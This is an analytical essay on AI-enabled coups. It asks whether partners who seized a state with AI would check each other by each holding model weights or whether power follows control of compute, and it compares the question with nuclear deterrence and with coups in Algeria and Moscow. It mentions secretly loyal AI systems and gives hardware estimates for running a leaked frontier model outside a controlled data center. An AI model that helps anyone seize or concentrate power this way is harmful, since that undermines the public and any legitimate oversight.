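# Model weights or computing power: what partners in an AI-enabled seizure of power would have to control

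## Weights, compute and what it means to control them

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by one person or a small group, in which advanced AI does much of the work that once required soldiers, officials and planners. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on how such a coup could succeed. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. What the winners could then do to one another is a separate question, which depends on what each of them controls.

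Suppose three partners have used an AI model to take over a government. One ran the company that trained the model, another was interior minister, and the third commanded the army. Each insisted on having a copy of the model during the takeover, and each now keeps an identical copy on a drive in a safe. The partners no longer trust each other. Does having a copy give each of them enough power to stand up to the other two, or does it matter more who can get into the data center where the model runs?

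### From the file to the power supply

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very long series of simple calculations. The model's weights are the learned numbers that go into those calculations. They are stored in a file as a long list, which can be run as the trained model only with the right software and hardware.

Training sets the weights. Developers repeatedly run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. This takes a great deal of compute, the capacity to run AI calculations, which requires working chips and the memory, networking, cooling and power they need. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call training the most compute-intensive part of AI development. Later refinements, such as further training on human feedback, typically take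 much less compute.

Inference means running a trained model to get output, which leaves the weights unchanged. A partner with a copy of the weights on a drive therefore doesn't need to repeat the training run, but does need hardware to run the model. One inference uses very little compute compared with a training run. Inferences add up, though, and Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that most AI compute already went to them. The amount of compute a user needs depends on the model's design and size, and on how many copies run at once.

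Engineers measure a language model's work in tokens, the units of text it reads or writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word memo is about 4,000 tokens. The amount of computation per token depends on the model's active parameters, which are the weights it uses to produce that token. Large models often contain many separate blocks of weights and use only a few at a time.

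Suppose a model has a trillion weights, of which 50 billion are active for any one token. At one byte per weight, the file takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes roughly 100 billion operations. It would take 2 trillion if all the weights were active. Using fewer weights per token reduces the amount of calculation, but the machine still needs enough memory for the whole file, because the next token may use different weights.

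The chips that do this work are accelerators, which are designed for AI calculations. They differ considerably in speed, so analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips. The H100 is an accelerator that Nvidia released in 2022, and a chip that does the same calculations twice as fast counts as two H100e. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two sites with the same total may differ in how well they run a large model.

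An accelerator has to be mounted in a server to work, usually alongside seven others, with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly what eight American homes draw on average. A data center combines thousands of servers with fast cabling, cooling equipment and transformers, and needs a grid connection or its own generators. Sastry and colleagues write that the largest cloud companies' data centers are typically above 100 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only about 140 sites of that size existed in 2023. At the power draw given above, 100 megawatts could run at most about 78,000 H100s, and fewer after allowing for cooling.

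A break anywhere along this chain stops the work, even if the drive in the safe is intact. The partners also could not quickly make up a loss with new chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could build.

### The powers to use, exclude and destroy

Among people who have just overthrown the legal order, custody matters much more than legal title. Custody means practical control over an asset, whoever legally owns it.

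Sastry and colleagues come close to this idea when they discuss why chips are easier to govern than software. To run calculations on a chip, a person must either possess it or rent time from someone who does, and the possessor can generally keep everyone else off it. The possessor usually does this with software that restricts who may send instructions over the network or, more crudely, by disconnecting the network or the power. A hacker may get in, but the possessor can watch for unexplained use of energy and compute, and expel them.

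Their readers are governments and other authorities that deal with companies and customers, and they can usually treat possession as a single, clear condition. That may not hold among conspirators, so it helps to divide custody into three powers: to use an asset, to exclude others from it, and to destroy it.

Suppose the partners' model runs in a single data center outside the capital. The executive's engineers hold the administrator accounts. They can start any job the executive wants and delete the logins of the minister's and commander's staff, so the executive has the power to use the chips and much of the power to exclude others. The minister, however, gives orders to the grid operator. If the site has no generators, the minister can shut it down for everyone, including the executive, with one phone call. The minister still cannot run the model. The commander controls neither the accounts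 nor the power supply, but has artillery within range and can wreck the building in an afternoon.

So the question of which partner "controls" the data center has no useful answer. The division also shows why exclusion differs from destruction, although either one leaves the chips idle. The minister can turn the power back on tomorrow, perhaps in return for something, but the commander cannot undo the shelling.

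The same three powers, to destroy, to exclude others and to use, work differently for the weights. Each partner can destroy their own copy, but would have to find the other partners' drives to destroy the rest. No partner can shut the others out of a file they already have. Each partner needs chips to run the file, so using the weights still depends on the data center.

### Rival and non-rival goods

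Much of this follows from economists' distinction between rival and non-rival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. A recipe is non-rival because any number of cooks can follow it at once.

One partner can use model weights without leaving less for the others. If the executive copies the file or runs it day and night, the minister's copy is unchanged. Chip time, however, has to be divided among the partners. If the data center holds 30,000 H100e and the three partners share it equally, each has 10,000. If the executive takes 20,000, the other two have 5,000 each, however many copies of the weights they own. Unused chip time also can't be saved for a crisis.

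This contrast is central to Sastry and colleagues' case for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use does not diminish another's. A chip has finite throughput, so two users cannot use the same part of its capacity at the same time. They wrote with regulation in mind, but this limit applies whatever the chip's holder intends, and they list the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute.

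A non-rival good can still be kept from others. If only one person has a file, that person can exclude everyone else for as long as it stays secret. Sastry and colleagues accordingly rate trained models "medium" for excludability and compute "high". Once others have a file, it is hard to take back. They note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Each of the three partners already has the file, so none of them can easily exclude the others.

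A single copy of a model can run on a relatively small amount of compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and engineers can often compress a large model to run on more modest machines. A partner who has the weights but not the data center might therefore still get some use out of them. Partners competing for chips are mostly competing over how much AI each can run, and how fast.

### Exclusive access, and a group that might split

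The underlying worry is what Forethought calls exclusive access, one of three ways it thinks AI could make coups more likely. The other two are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader and AI systems that are secretly loyal to one.

In the exclusive-access argument, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They argue that the danger comes when only a few people have such systems. If everyone had them, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check.

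They expect access to narrow in two ways. First, there may be fewer projects at the frontier, because training costs are rising and governments may merge development into a single program. AI that automates AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. A footnote cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months after full automation. Second, access may narrow within a project as managers restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer staff, AI systems replace researchers who used to need access, and executives or senior officials demand unrestricted use for themselves. These executives and officials can also direct more compute to their own work.

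The narrowing is a forecast, and the authors give reasons to doubt it. The number of organizations training models near the frontier had grown in the years before they wrote, catching up may become cheaper, and thieves may steal and spread weights. The authors judge these reasons weaker than the reasons to expect the narrowing.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the report, Davidson describes the advantage as something close to custody, with the plotters controlling very powerful AI and denying their opponents anything similar. He is less sure that this would be enough. He thinks the most obvious use of exclusive access, for a head of state who had nothing else, would be to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government. He also notes that a rival with a good AI model could not simply install it in the army's robots, because the government controls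 the machines. His remark is about weapons, but the same gap between having the software and having the hardware applies to data centers.

All of this sets a small group against everyone else. A skeptic may reply that the group would not stay together, because whatever lets a few people overpower a country might let one of them overpower the rest. Forethought touches on this mainly from the ruler's side, noting that a successful leader could replace even close allies with AI systems. In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, briefly raises the question of whether an admiral might turn robot soldiers against a president. Davidson agrees that someone in the military could, though he thinks the people who procure and set up the software would be better placed to do it.

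Whether such a group would split depends on many things, including fear, ambition, old grudges and what each member can control. A partner who could retaliate in kind against any attack is in a different position from one who relies on the others' goodwill.

The Forethought report could support two opposite views on whether sharing a model's weights is enough for partners to check each other. If wide access lets the actors in a society check each other, then giving each partner a copy of the model might let the partners do so too. But the best results require compute for inference, and in an appendix on rules for AI use, the report warns that sharing a model may not be enough if that compute remains under the control of a few actors. It also says that no small group should have far stronger AI for research than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute.

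Neither passage is about partners in a coup, and little published work discusses them. The two positions below are therefore reconstructions, and no author named so far has defended either in this form. The equality claim is that partners who each hold a copy of the weights have equal power. The compute claim is that power among holders of the same weights depends on who controls compute.

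## The claim that copies make partners equal, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

The claim that copies make partners equal is appealing because a similar balance of power seems to have worked before. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other for four decades, and each could have ruined the other, but neither attacked. If a copy of the weights gave every partner a comparable power to hurt the rest, the executive, the minister and the commander might tolerate one another in a similar way. Whether they would depends on what held the superpowers back, and on whether a copy of the weights shares the relevant properties of nuclear weapons.

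### Four premises

The claim breaks down into four premises:

1. Copying the weights costs almost nothing.
2. Whoever holds a copy can use it without the others' consent.
3. Every copy gives its holder the same capability.
4. Equal capability deters the partners from betraying one another.

Betrayal here means any move by one or two partners to strip another of power, whether by dismissal, arrest or murder. If all four premises hold, giving each partner a copy of the model weights on the first day is enough to protect them from betrayal, and it doesn't matter who runs the data center.

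The premise that model weights are easy to copy is the best supported. A one-terabyte file crosses a gigabit office connection in a little over two hours. Warheads are harder to copy, because a state that wants one more has to find more plutonium or enriched uranium. A state that wants its first has to keep a technical program going for years, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought this requirement alone would keep most unstable governments from starting.

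The premise about consent is plausible for a plain file, because the minister can open it without a login from the executive. It fails if someone else has encrypted the file and kept the key, or if the minister has no machine that can run it. The premise about capability is true in the sense that two identical files, run with the same software and settings, give equally good answers to the same question. But the partners may differ in how many questions they can ask in a day.

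The last premise is a general claim about deterrence and has little to do with AI. Strategists argued about it for much of the Cold War, and several of the best known rejected it in this form.

### What makes an arsenal deter

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made the point in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, with the example of the Old West revolver, nicknamed the equalizer. It let either of two men kill the other, but it didn't ensure that both would die. The man who shot first usually lived, so each had a reason to shoot first, and knowing that the other had the same reason made it stronger. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by going first. Schelling concluded that symmetry is not enough for deterrence, and that the balance must also be stable, meaning that neither side can destroy the other's ability to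 strike back by attacking first.

The two gunfighters have exactly equal weapons, but that equality does nothing to keep them alive. Equal capability therefore deters betrayal only if other conditions hold. Five such conditions recur in the work of Schelling, Waltz and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, though none of them lists the conditions this way and they disagreed about how hard a stable balance was to achieve.

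**A small nuclear arsenal is enough to deter an attack.** A nuclear state can ruin its enemy without first defeating the enemy's army. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, thought deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of its population and at least half of its industry. Waltz calls such figures absurdly high. He asks whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that deterrence comes from having enough weapons to destroy the other side's cities, which doesn't require having more weapons than the other side. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, an Air University article, cites that argument against the idea that a larger stockpile brings an advantage.

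Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that nuclear powers hold each other in check only if enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. Many commentators in the 1950s assumed that the balance was automatic. Wohlstetter, who worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, wrote that a squadron of heavy bombers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and that a single $16 million missile could destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one or better. An editorial preface to the article in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* told readers to plan around "what we would have left".

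**The holder can fire it.** Surviving weapons are useless if the order to fire never arrives. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles between peacetime and a completed retaliation, one of which was making and communicating the decision. Submarines and airborne bombers were good at surviving, but an enemy could jam their radio links and destroy the command centers. Joint control also made the decision harder to reach. The United States was then placing missiles in Europe under arrangements that gave the host governments a say in firing them, and the missiles might never be launched if the two governments disagreed about an ambiguous warning.

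**Defense is poor.** Retaliation has to get through defenses and do harm when it arrives. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters. Good blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60, and shelters deep in rock might raise it to more than a thousand. Waltz, writing two decades later, thought a few hundred warheads would destroy either superpower as a working society, whatever its civil defense.

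**A nuclear missile stays useful for years.** Waltz takes this point from Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete, because battleships fight other battleships. A missile aimed at a city doesn't have to fight other missiles. As long as it can survive and get through, a rival's newer model doesn't make it less useful.

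### Why 200 warheads can hold off 5,000

China and the Soviet Union were in roughly this position at the end of the 1970s. Waltz discusses a 1979 estimate by an analyst who used the pen name Justin Galen. Galen estimated that China had 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, as many intermediate-range ones and 80 obsolete bombers, a total of 200 to 240 missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union had about 6,000 strategic warheads. Galen doubted that China could deter it, partly because Soviet intelligence had almost certainly located nearly every Chinese missile and aircraft.

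Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that locating virtually all of China's nuclear weapons would not be enough if the few that remained could reach Soviet cities. A major attack on the ten largest Soviet cities would have hit a quarter of the country's industrial capacity and a quarter of its urban population. He couldn't think of anything the Soviet Union might gain from China that was worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk, Tomsk and possibly Moscow.

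This is less reassuring than it seems, because a small arsenal may be destroyed before it can be used. The journalist Richard Rovere once wrote that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the bombs would reach their targets. He put the chance of one bomber surviving the enemy's attack at about one in a million, even if the ten were kept at separate bases in very strong shelters.

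The same calculation works for 200 warheads against 5,000. If the larger state knows where all 200 are, it can send 25 of its own warheads to each. If each has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that even one of the 200 survives is about 1 in 170,000, so the smaller state has effectively no deterrent. But if 40 of the 200 are on submarines that the larger state cannot find, those 40 survive. Even if half of them malfunction, 20 still reach their targets, and the larger state cannot use its thousands of warheads to protect its cities.

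So the smaller state's safety depends much more on having places to hide its weapons than on the ratio between the stockpiles. Schelling similarly wrote that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 percent chance of surviving.

Schelling also showed that larger stocks can make a balance more stable. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile again has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the attacker has to fire a little over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. He called this a much simplified picture and not a strong argument for an arms race. But it suggests that making more of something can protect it, which matters for model weights because anyone can copy them in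 an afternoon.

### Objections to the nuclear argument

Waltz and Wohlstetter disagree most sharply about how often the conditions hold. Wohlstetter thinks that surviving a first strike takes constant, expensive effort and that a state can easily get it wrong. Waltz thinks it is fairly easy, because warheads are small and can be moved. An attacker would need to know how many there are, where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 percent of them, but it would not promise 100 percent. Waltz suggests that a poor country could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, leaving its neighbors to guess which are real. Waltz's argument seems stronger for small, mobile weapons, and Wohlstetter's for bombers parked at known airfields.

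Another objection is that a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and may provoke a second attack, so an aggressor might count on it not to retaliate. Waltz answers that the aggressor would be risking its existence on the victim's good sense, and few governments would take that risk. Schelling thought that limited retaliation might be more believable than a threat of mutual suicide. A contributor to *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Jervis's work, doubts that such strikes would stay limited, because amid the devastation the Soviet leadership might have mistaken a warning shot for the start of general war.

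Mutual fear can also grow when nobody wants a war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could each become more likely to attack because each fears what the other fears. His remedy was to protect both sides' retaliatory forces, so that neither has to hurry. He also argued in *The strategy of conflict* that a state with no plan to attack has an interest in letting its rival watch, so that the rival can see clearly that no attack is planned.

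Accidents are a further risk. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that more nuclear states will make the world less stable. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the contest unfair, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Waltz replies that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons, and that small arsenals are easier to control than large ones. He adds that if deterrence did fail, a few warheads would probably make everyone more cautious. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* describes this as a world of safety nets beneath safety nets. Waltz's point about incentives doesn't really answer Sagan, because accidents happen even when owners have every incentive to avoid them.

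Some scholars doubt that additional nuclear weapons stop mattering once a state has enough. Preble and Ruiz (2026) survey these scholars' work in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* and argue against it. Matthew Kroenig argues that a superior arsenal gives a state the upper hand in a crisis. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press concluded in 2006 that the United States was close to being able to disarm its rivals, and Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that retaliatory forces are more vulnerable than most people assumed. Preble and Ruiz respond with the records of four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis and the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. They find leaders who experienced superiority as irrelevant or as a source of dangerous pressure.

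They also accuse their opponents of confusing deterrence, which discourages someone from acting, with compellence, which forces someone to act or to stop. A copy of the weights might deter the executive from having the minister arrested, yet be no help in forcing the executive to hand over a third of the chips. The equality claim, as stated, covers only deterrence, although partners who expected equal power would probably want both.

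None of the replies removes the largest uncertainty, which is that the evidence comes from a single stretch of history. Decades without nuclear war fit both Waltz's theory and simple luck. Preble and Ruiz themselves report that in at least one of their four cases, whether war broke out depended on one person's judgment, through a mechanism that no head of state controlled.

### Holding a weapon and being able to fire it

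The partners in a seizure of power are factions inside one state, whereas the comparison so far has treated each state as a single owner with a single will. Waltz had little fear that nuclear weapons would be used in a struggle within a state. "Who would they aim at?" he asked of the contenders. A general who wants to rule from the capital has reason not to destroy it. Waltz allowed that one side in a civil war might fire at the other's stronghold, but he thought soldiers with political ambitions would be more interested in troops than in nuclear weapons.

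Nuclear states have tried to separate possession of a weapon from the ability to fire it. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The United States began installing PALs in the early 1960s, largely because it kept warheads in allied countries, where a weapon might have only a few American guards to protect it from the host's army. The early PALs were little more than combination locks. Later versions block the arming circuits until someone enters the right code, and disable the weapon after several wrong ones. Designers place the lock deep inside the warhead so that a thief cannot simply wire around it.

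The soldiers guarding such a weapon can move, hide or wreck it, but they can't set off a nuclear explosion until higher command sends the code. The lock mostly delays unauthorized use, since a state with skilled weapons engineers could eventually take the warhead apart and reuse the material. But if an attack kills the people who know the codes, the surviving weapons may be useless. For decades, American missile submarines went to sea without these locks so that their crews could still retaliate.

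#### Algeria, April 1961

France had tested three nuclear devices in the Algerian Sahara and was preparing a fourth when four of its generals revolted. They opposed Algerian independence and suspected President Charles de Gaulle of negotiating it in secret. *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021) begins with Radio Algiers announcing on April 22, 1961, that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara. The revolt lasted four days and, by Vaïsse's count, barely five nights. On April 25, during the revolt, the French team exploded the fourth device.

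Until then the test team, whose commanders answered to Paris, had the device at Reggane in the desert. The rebels claimed the territory around it. Nobody could have dropped the device on a city, because it was an experimental assembly and France did not yet have a bomb ready for its aircraft. The rebels might still have used it to bargain or to frighten people. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) says only that they "conceivably might have ended up with" it.

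Historians disagree about how close that came to happening, and about whether Paris brought the test forward to prevent it. Preparations had begun before the revolt, so the date alone is weak evidence that it did. The explosion was smaller than planned, which some people attribute to haste. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) recommends Bruno Tertrais's monograph on the episode, whose title has "Nuclear Coup" in quotation marks, followed by a question mark.

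Whatever the motive, firing the device meant the rebels could not seize it. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* records 13 later underground tests, 11 of them after Algerian independence in July 1962. The peace agreement let France keep its desert testing facilities until 1967.

#### Moscow, August 1991

On August 18, 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea and cut his communications. He had with him one of the three briefcases that Soviet leaders could use to authorize a nuclear launch. Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, who had joined the plot, had another, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the third.

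The briefcase, known as the Cheget, is a communications terminal with no launch button. The leader uses it to consult the others and to send permission to the General Staff, which then transmits the orders and codes that the missile crews need. With the lines cut, Gorbachev, the lawful head of state, had no working control over the world's largest nuclear arsenal for about three days. He could not authorize a launch, and the officers who looked after his briefcase soon took it back to Moscow.

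It is less clear who did. Some accounts say the plotters could not have launched anything without the president's briefcase. Others say the defense minister and the General Staff could have launched without it, since the staff handled the codes. The commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy reportedly agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. Much of this rests on what participants said afterwards, when having resisted the coup helped their careers. If the reports are right, Yazov's briefcase gave him much less power than it seemed to, because it worked only through officers who had decided not to obey him.

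#### Ukraine, 1991 to 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil, more than Britain, France and China combined. It also had thousands of shorter-range weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine's government claimed administrative control over the strategic forces and asked their officers to swear loyalty to the new state. It could guard the bases, close the roads and, as a last resort, wreck the missiles.

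Launch control stayed in Moscow. The former Soviet republics had agreed that the Russian president would decide on any use together with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but Ukraine had no technical means to enforce this under the agreement. Ukrainian officials looked for ways to block a launch from their territory, and outsiders still disagree about how much progress they made. In the terms used for the partners' data center, Moscow had most of the power to use the weapons, while Ukraine had the power to destroy them and some power to exclude Moscow.

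Historians also argue about whether Ukraine could have gained full control of the weapons. Its factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems, so its engineers might have replaced the launch controls within a year or two. But it had no complete industry for making or maintaining warheads, and the missiles were designed to reach other continents, which made them awkward to use against neighboring Russia. Washington and Moscow would also have fiercely opposed any attempt.

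Ukraine never tested whether it could fire the missiles. In 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, money for dismantling, and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 made the decision look worse to many people, but they don't show that Ukraine could have fired the missiles. In the early 1990s Ukraine had nine times as many warheads as the 200 in the earlier example, but they were mainly useful for what it could get in exchange for them.

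### The five conditions applied to weights

Weights do best at surviving a first strike. If the executive's men break into the minister's house and take the drive, they cannot know whether there is another in a cousin's attic or on a server abroad. The minister can easily make more copies, and each one gives the executive another place to search. In Waltz's account, an attacker must know the exact number and location of the warheads, and this is even harder to find out for files. Paris could solve its problem in the desert by exploding the only device there, but a partner who destroys one drive may achieve nothing, because there may be other copies.

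A surviving file is not enough to deter an attack, though, because an attacker looks for the weakest part of the system. If the minister's copy can run only in a large building with a known address, the executive can ignore the file in the attic and cut off the building.

The condition that a small stock is enough looks much less likely to hold. Waltz separates forces for fighting, which states have to compare with their rivals' forces, from forces for deterring, which only need to be able to do unacceptable harm. A partner would mostly want an advanced model for tasks that resemble fighting. It might plan arrests, find informers, win over garrison commanders or break into the other partners' networks while protecting its owner's. The other partners' models would be working against it in all of these tasks, so it matters who has more copies running. A few uses, such as designing a pathogen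 or wrecking the power grid, are closer to using a warhead, because one success may be enough. But the minister lives in the same country and would be threatening to ruin it for everyone, which raises Waltz's question of whom to aim at.

It is also unclear what the minister would be threatening to do. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, points out that anyone who wants to exploit a power to hurt has to know what the adversary treasures, and the adversary has to understand what behavior will bring the harm. Everyone knows what a hydrogen bomb does to a city, but if the minister says "I have the model too", the executive may reasonably ask what the minister intends to do with it. The minister could answer, "I would turn your own guards against you." That may be true, but the minister cannot easily prove it in advance, and a demonstration would show the executive which guards to replace.

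In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling compared the balance of terror to the old custom of exchanging hostages, which let partners who distrusted each other strike a bargain. Nuclear weapons hold whole populations hostage from thousands of miles away. Swapping copies of the model weights doesn't let the partners threaten anything the others value, though the commander can do so with artillery.

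Having three partners creates a further difficulty. Waltz thought that two great powers kept the peace more easily than several would, because each knew whom to worry about. With three or more, alliances shift and everyone's estimates become uncertain. He was less worried about coalitions of smaller nuclear states, because he believed that two modest nuclear arsenals do not add up to a great one. But the staff, soldiers and machines of two partners do add up, so the minister may be a match for the executive alone and still lose to the executive and the commander together.

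It is unclear whether defense would be poor, and the partners' equality may weaken deterrence by helping the defender. Owning a missile does not help its owner stop one, but an executive with the same model as the minister can use it to look for the weaknesses that the minister's copy would find, and repair them first. The minister has the advantage of needing only one gap, while the executive has to close them all. However, the executive may have more machines and more time, and can disconnect some systems. Nobody has observed a conflict between two such opponents, so any confident prediction of the outcome is a guess.

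A more serious weakness is that a copy can become outdated. Unlike the missiles Brodie described, AI models have to compete with others of their kind. If the executive keeps training better versions, the minister's unchanged copy will become obsolete, as older battleships did after *Dreadnought*. This could happen very quickly if AI comes to automate AI research, as Forethought thinks it may. That forecast may be wrong, and an old model can still be dangerous, but a copy that the partners shared on the first day keeps them equal only until someone has a better model.

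The remaining condition is that the holder can fire the weapon. An unencrypted file has no PAL, so the minister doesn't need a code from another capital, as Kyiv did in 1992. But Ukraine had missiles in silos with fuel, warheads and trained crews, and mainly lacked the authority to launch them. The minister has full authority over the copy of the weights but lacks the computing power to run the model.

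## What a copy of the weights lets its holder do

How much computing power the minister would need depends on the model. One recent example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched on July 16, 2026. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights, which Moonshot published on July 27. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Nearly every layer contains 896 separate blocks of weights, and the model selects 16 of them for each token.

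K3 came close to the best models of the time. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored it at 57 on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 is a reasonable stand-in for the model in the partners' safes, though theirs would presumably be more capable.

### Copying the file and fitting it into memory

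Moonshot's model is easy to copy, even though it is one of the largest open-weight models. Moonshot stores most of the 2.8 trillion weights at four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and some parts kept at higher precision bring the download to 1.56 TB. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry that in about 21 minutes.

Running the model is harder, because accelerators work quickly only on weights in their own memory. The whole 1.56 TB has to be in memory, even though each token uses less than 4 percent of the weights. Nvidia's B200 chips have 180 to 192 GB each, depending on the version, so the eight in a server hold at most 1,536 GB, which is too little for the file. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, with 288 GB each, hold 2,304 GB, which leaves 744 GB to spare.

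The developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, reached the same minimum in practice. Their launch-day guide, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), calls for one server with eight B300s or two servers with eight B200s each. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends many more accelerators, at least 64, with fast links between them.

One server would fit in a locked room at the ministry. If the minister can get a suitable one, the ministry can run the copy in the safe without the executive's data center. This supports the equality claim, but it leaves open how much work the copy could do.

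### Memory for long conversations

The spare memory holds the model's record of the conversation. In the standard design, a language model stores a record of every earlier token and uses the whole record to generate the next one, so the record grows with the conversation. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers work this way. The other 69 keep a summary of fixed size, which the model updates as it processes the text.

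The memory K3 needs for a conversation, on top of its weights, can be calculated from the settings listed in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Each of the 24 layers stores 576 numbers per token, or 13,824 in all. At two bytes per number, that is about 27.6 kilobytes per token. A conversation of the maximum length, 1,048,576 tokens, therefore needs 29 GB.

The 744 GB left over on eight B300s would therefore hold about 25 conversations of maximum length. Sixty-four B300s have 18,432 GB, which leaves 16,872 GB after the weights, or room for about 580 such conversations. Eight times as many chips give nearly 23 times as much room because the weights take up 1.56 TB either way. Both conversation counts are overestimates, because they leave out the fixed-size summaries and the working space the software needs, and assume that no chip stores a record that another chip already has.

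Duplicate records can take up most of the memory available for conversations. A user who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran K3 on 16 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. The weights took almost 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB. After working space, about 8 GB per chip remained for conversations, which the software reported was enough for 308,608 tokens. That number matches the 27.6 kilobytes per token worked out above only if every chip kept its own full set of records. Together, the 16 chips could hold less than a third of one conversation at maximum length.

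A minister with two such servers could still hold ordinary conversations with the model, but could not have it read a year of another ministry's correspondence in one go.

### A slow copy and a busy one

On those 16 H200s, K3 generated 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. At that speed, a 3,000-word memo would take four minutes, plus the time K3 takes to write out its reasoning before answering. When the user sent 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, but each request got fewer than three. The same memo would then take about 25 minutes.

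Newer chips run K3 faster, partly because the H200 lacks circuits for K3's four-bit format. Lambda, which rents out accelerators, measured 298 tokens a second on 16 B200s, divided among 32 requests. The vLLM team got 111 tokens a second for one user from eight chips of the B300's generation. That rose to 331 when a small extra model predicted several tokens ahead and K3 verified the predictions.

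Running day and night, Lambda's two servers would write almost 26 million tokens a day. That is plenty for a plotter who wants advice, draft decrees and a few dozen documents analyzed at a time, but very little for large projects. According to DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026), Artificial Analysis used 130 million output tokens to evaluate K3 on its index once, which would have taken Lambda's servers about five days.

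*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that sells AI services, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is roughly 300,000 times the 129 million or so that Lambda's setup handled each day, counting both the tokens it read and those it wrote. The comparison is loose because the Fireworks total includes smaller models that need much less calculation per token. But it gives an idea of the gap between having a working model and running enough of it to watch every official in a country.

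### What happened once everyone had the same file

The release of K3 is also a rough test of the claim that copies of the weights make their holders equal. Since July 27, a student with a large enough drive has been able to store the same weights as Amazon. If the claim is right, it should matter little who runs the model.

The premise that every copy of a model's weights has the same capability holds up well if capability means the quality of its answers. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 11 companies that sell access to K3, including Amazon, Databricks and Moonshot itself. On three sets of test questions, each company's version scored between 95 and 101 percent of the reference version's score.

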